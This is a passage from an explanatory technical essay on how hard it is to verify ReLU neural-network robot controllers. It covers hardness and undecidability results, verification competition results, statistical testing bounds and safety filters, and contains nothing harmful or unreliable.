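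The difference can also be seen geometrically, by drawing each neuron's weights as an arrow from the origin. The arrows of the two added terms, (1, 0) and (0, 1), span a square. The arrow of the subtracted term, (1, 1), is the diagonal of that square and lies inside it, so the network is never negative. The arrow (1, 1.1) extends past the top of the square, so the network that subtracts it can be negative. In general, the added and subtracted terms each span a shape called a zonotope, and the network is surjective exactly when neither zonotope contains the other.

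Biases don't affect whether the output can take every value. A bias changes a ReLU term by at most the size of the bias, so all the biases together change the output by a limited amount. The output therefore takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values with the biases exactly when it does without them. Because the output is continuous, it then also takes every value in between.

A few checks are enough for a small network. The lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 0, where the neurons of f switch on or off, cut the plane into six wedges. Within each wedge f is linear, so it can be negative there only if it is negative along one of the wedge's edges, and checking one point on each edge is sufficient. The value of f is 1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and 0 at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so f is never negative. With m neurons and d inputs, the number of edges can grow to the smaller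 of 2mᵈ⁻¹ and 2ᵐ⁺¹. For 100 neurons and 10 inputs, that limit is 2 × 10¹⁸, and a computer that checked a billion edges a second would need about 63 years.

The hardness proof shows that a cleverer method is unlikely to avoid this growth in every case. It starts from a problem about points joined by edges with positive or negative weights. Can we divide the points into two groups so that the weights of the edges between the groups add up to more than zero? Froese and colleagues build a network that takes one number per point and computes the sum of

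w × |xᵢ − xⱼ|

over all edges, where w is the edge's weight. Two ReLU neurons are enough for each absolute value, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). If every point in one group gets 1 and every other point gets 0, the output is the total weight between the groups.

For example, suppose three points have edges of weight 2 between A and B, −1 between A and C, and −3 between B and C. Separating A from the others gives 2 − 1 = 1, separating B gives −1, and separating C gives −4. Because the first total is positive, the network has a positive output. Froese and colleagues prove that a network of this kind has a positive output only if some division of the points has a positive total, so a fast test for positive outputs would also be a fast test for whether such a division exists. Fifty points can be divided into two groups in about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ ways.

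"The output is never positive" is a safety property that holds exactly when that test returns "no", so verification is at least as hard as the problem about points. Researchers already knew that verification was hard for larger networks. In 2017 Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network can map some input in one set to an output in another, when linear inequalities define both sets. Sälzer and Lange later repaired some problems in that proof, as Schilling and Zimmermann note in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*. Froese and colleagues add that one hidden layer and one output are enough to make the problem hard.

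Most robots have several motors, so their controllers have several outputs. Froese and colleagues can test a network with one output by searching for a positive and a negative value, but they have no similarly simple test for two or more outputs. They suspect that deciding surjectivity is even harder in that case.

It is also easier to prove that a network is unsafe than to prove that it is safe. One input that produces a forbidden output is enough to prove a network unsafe, and anyone can check the proof by running the network on that input. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, some safe networks have no comparably short proof of safety.

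### Why a smaller input region does not remove the hardness

Restricting the inputs makes it possible to prove a safety property, but in the worst case it doesn't make the proof easier to find. Froese and colleagues show that verification stays hard for any input set that contains a ball, however small.

The reason is the scaling property. Shrinking the input to a network without biases shrinks the output without changing its sign, so a network that has a positive output anywhere also has one arbitrarily close to the origin. Biases can move this pattern to any point in the input set. For example, if x₁ is replaced with x₁ − 3 and x₂ with x₂ − 7 in the network with the weight 1.1, it outputs −0.1 at (3, 8) and −0.0001 at (3, 7.001). Limiting the inputs to within a hundredth of (3, 7) therefore doesn't exclude the negative outputs or reduce the work needed to find them.

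However, the theorem allows the difficult network to be built specifically for the region. In a trained network, many neurons may stay on or off throughout a small region, which leaves fewer cases to check. Branch and bound relies on this when it splits the inputs into smaller regions.

The theorem doesn't apply to a finite list of inputs, because such a list contains no ball. Bak and Tran avoided the theorem this way by rounding the aircraft system's inputs to a grid. This works for a system with few inputs, but a grid over the 69 numbers in the successor humanoid policy's observation would be far too large.

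### No algorithm can decide every closed loop

The limits are stricter once the robot is running. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that whether the controller and robot ever reach a given set of states is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer the question for every system, even within a very simple class. In this class, each system starts from a single known state, and the next state is simply the network's output. The networks are ReLU networks with whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. The problem is also undecidable with one hidden layer, if that layer is wide and the network has more inputs and outputs.

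The proof makes the network run a computer program made of numbered instructions that act on two counters. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it unless it is zero, jumps to another line if the counter is zero, or stops. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that no algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it eventually stops.

The system's state consists of the current line number and the two counters, and every control step carries out one instruction. ReLU neurons can do all the necessary arithmetic. For instance, ReLU(c − 1) subtracts 1 from a counter c without going below zero. To test whether the program is at line 5, let p be the line number and h = ReLU(p − 4). Then

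ReLU(h − 2 ReLU(h − 1))

is 1 if p is 5 and 0 for any other whole number. If the engineer defines the unsafe states as those at the "stop" line, the system is safe exactly when the program runs forever. An algorithm that could verify every such controller could therefore decide which programs stop.

The difficulty comes from the unlimited number of steps. Schilling and Zimmermann show that, for a large class of physical models, a program can check one step, then two, and so on, completing each check. If a collision is possible, the program eventually finds it; otherwise, it may run forever. These are the models that a certain kind of finite automaton can represent when it reads numbers as infinite strings of binary digits. They include models of robots whose motion switches between several linear formulas.

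Undecidability also doesn't prevent proofs about particular controllers. The certificate for the cart covers all future time and fits in a few lines. Real computers store numbers with finite precision, so three 64-bit numbers have about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible combinations. An algorithm could in principle check them all, but no computer could finish in practice.

### What tools manage in practice

These results concern worst-case networks. Two annual competitions give a better idea of what verification tools can do with the networks that engineers train.

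*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for tools that try to prove statements about a network's inputs and outputs. Eleven teams submitted tools by mid-July, compared with eight the previous year (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The time limits for a benchmark's questions may total at most six hours. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN-style linear relaxation with branch and bound.

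The table lists some of the networks in the 2026 competition. A network's inclusion doesn't mean that any tool answered every question about it.

| Benchmark | Weights | Input numbers | What the tools had to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSNC-ReLU, a drone controller with its physics | 275 | 6 | Stability within a region |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice over ranges of positions and speeds |
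| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Whether tiny changes to an image can change its label |
| Taxiing aircraft, including the image generator | 203,000 | 4 | Whether the steering stays close to a linear formula |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Whether changes to one or more pixels can change the label |

The number of weights is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, but each question about it concerns small changes to one picture. A proof for one picture of a road doesn't cover a picture of the same road in the rain. An ACAS Xu network is about ten thousand times smaller, but the questions about it cover a much larger share of the possible inputs.

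The vision transformers are the closest in design to modern robot policies. Because transformers are hard to verify, the ones in the benchmark have only two or three layers and use BatchNorm instead of layer normalisation. BatchNorm lacks the bounded output that Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem depends on, so verifying these networks would not show that tools can handle the transformers in the theorem. The questions allow each pixel to change by only 1/255 of its range, with a time limit of 100 seconds.

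Even a correct proof may not match what the robot's computer does. Many tools model arithmetic as exact, while the computer rounds after each operation. Ladner and colleagues report that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both counted as correct. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers recomputed each output with a fixed version of the software. They acknowledge that results very close to a limit can still depend on rounding. An engineer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than the robot needs.

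#### Closed-loop proofs

The competition for verifying closed-loop systems uses smaller networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 benchmarks, including cruise control, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. All the controllers receive a few physical quantities instead of camera images, and no system has more than 12 state variables.

The tool CORA divided the benchmarks into 23 cases. It proved the required property in 14, found a violation in seven and reached no answer in two. All but one of the cases took less than four minutes.

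| Case | Controller | Result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control, 5 seconds | Five layers of 20 neurons | Proved | 3 s |
| Quadrotor, 5 seconds | Three hidden layers of 64 | Proved | 33 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | Two hidden layers of 64 | Proved | 412 s |
| Navigation, robust training | Two hidden layers of 64 | Proved | 2 s |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 seconds | Two hidden layers of 256 | No answer | 95 s |

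A proof may be possible only for part of the original problem. For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded only after its developers reduced each side of the starting region to 40% of its length. The region has four dimensions, so the proof covers 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original volume. Simulated flights of the docking spacecraft looked stable, but the computed set of possible states grew until it was too large to prove anything.

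The two navigation controllers are the same size, but CORA verified one about 180 times faster than the other. The one that was faster to verify was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, so that it would respond less erratically to small differences. The training method can therefore matter as much as the verification tool, at least for small networks.

### The gap to current robot models

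The layer sizes of the docking controller imply about 68,000 weights, the most of any controller whose layer sizes Sasaki and colleagues give. The humanoid policy that Jiang and Haghtalab cite has 1.4 million, about 20 times as many. OpenVLA has about 7 billion, about 100,000 times as many as the docking controller.

Learned robot policies are also harder to verify for reasons other than their number of weights. The docking controller receives four numbers, whereas a camera-driven policy receives images. The quadrotor takes 50 control steps in its 5 seconds of flight, while the successor humanoid policy would take 250 in the same time. The error in the computed set can grow at every step. A proof about walking would also have to cover every moment at which a foot might strike the ground.

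In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues identify large policies as a bottleneck for verification. Many verification tools accept only feedforward networks of limited depth, built from piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU, while the best robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion. Researchers have begun to extend reachability methods to these designs, but according to the survey, verifying real robot policies will require further extensions or new methods.

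Even with a better tool, an engineer must first state what the robot should do. The survey finds that requirements become harder to write down as the robot's surroundings become harder to model. It identifies no specification method that handles random events and incomplete observations together, although a household robot faces both.

According to the survey, researchers are likely to accept weaker guarantees in return for methods that work on larger systems. One such method is run-time monitoring, in which a program stops the robot when it detects an error. Monitoring already works on real one-armed and two-armed robots, but it offers no proof before the robot starts. It also helps only if stopping is safe, which it may not be for a humanoid in mid-stride.

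### What statistical bounds can and cannot establish

Testing can give a guarantee for a network of any size, but only a statistical one. If a robot fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. The simulated arm controlled by POLICEd RL completed 500 episodes without a violation, which supports a bound of 0.6%. A bound of one failure in a million would require about 3 million failure-free episodes.

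Such a bound can be correct even though the system is unsafe. Bak and Tran's random tests of the aircraft system with converging altitudes averaged 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million encounters, so about 93% of batches that size would contain none. A tester with one of those batches could correctly claim a collision rate below two in a million, but someone who could choose the encounter would need only one that ends in a collision.

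The bound also applies only to situations like those in the tests, because a new kitchen, a different camera or an attacker can change the failure rate.

Work on vision-language-action models includes both proofs and measurements. The theorem behind the AEGIS filter is proved, but it applies to the filter, not to the actions the large model would output on its own. English and colleagues (2026) measured collision rates for their constrained version of flow matching in simulated episodes. With suitable sampling, such measurements can support a statistical bound on the collision rate in similar scenes, but they can't rule out a collision in a particular new scene.

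### What would shift the balance

It is currently much easier to verify a filter than a large network, because the filter's proof doesn't get harder as the network grows. But a filter for a camera-driven robot often contains networks of its own. AEGIS, for example, relies on a vision-language model to pick the obstacle, so verifying only the filter still leaves a large network whose errors nobody has bounded.

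A filter also can't ensure that the robot will do its job. A cart that never moves is safe, so a filter would not intervene. Several of the closed-loop benchmarks require the system to reach a goal, such as a parking position, within a set time. Proving that it will do so requires facts about the network's outputs, so engineers have a reason to verify the network even when a filter already prevents collisions.

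The humanoid policy would be a good test of whether this is feasible. A convincing proof would leave the policy's transformer unmodified, including the layer normalisation, and cover a useful range of walking states over several steps. It would also have to account for errors in the joint sensors and in the model of the ground. Such a proof might become possible if training on sets of states made transformers easier to verify, as it did for the small navigation controller. Engineers could then reasonably verify the whole network for robots that rely mainly on their own joint readings.

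For robots with cameras, the most useful result would be a proven limit on perception errors over a realistic range of scenes. That would favour using the filter over proving properties of the whole network, since such a proof would also have to account for everything else in the image that might change the action.
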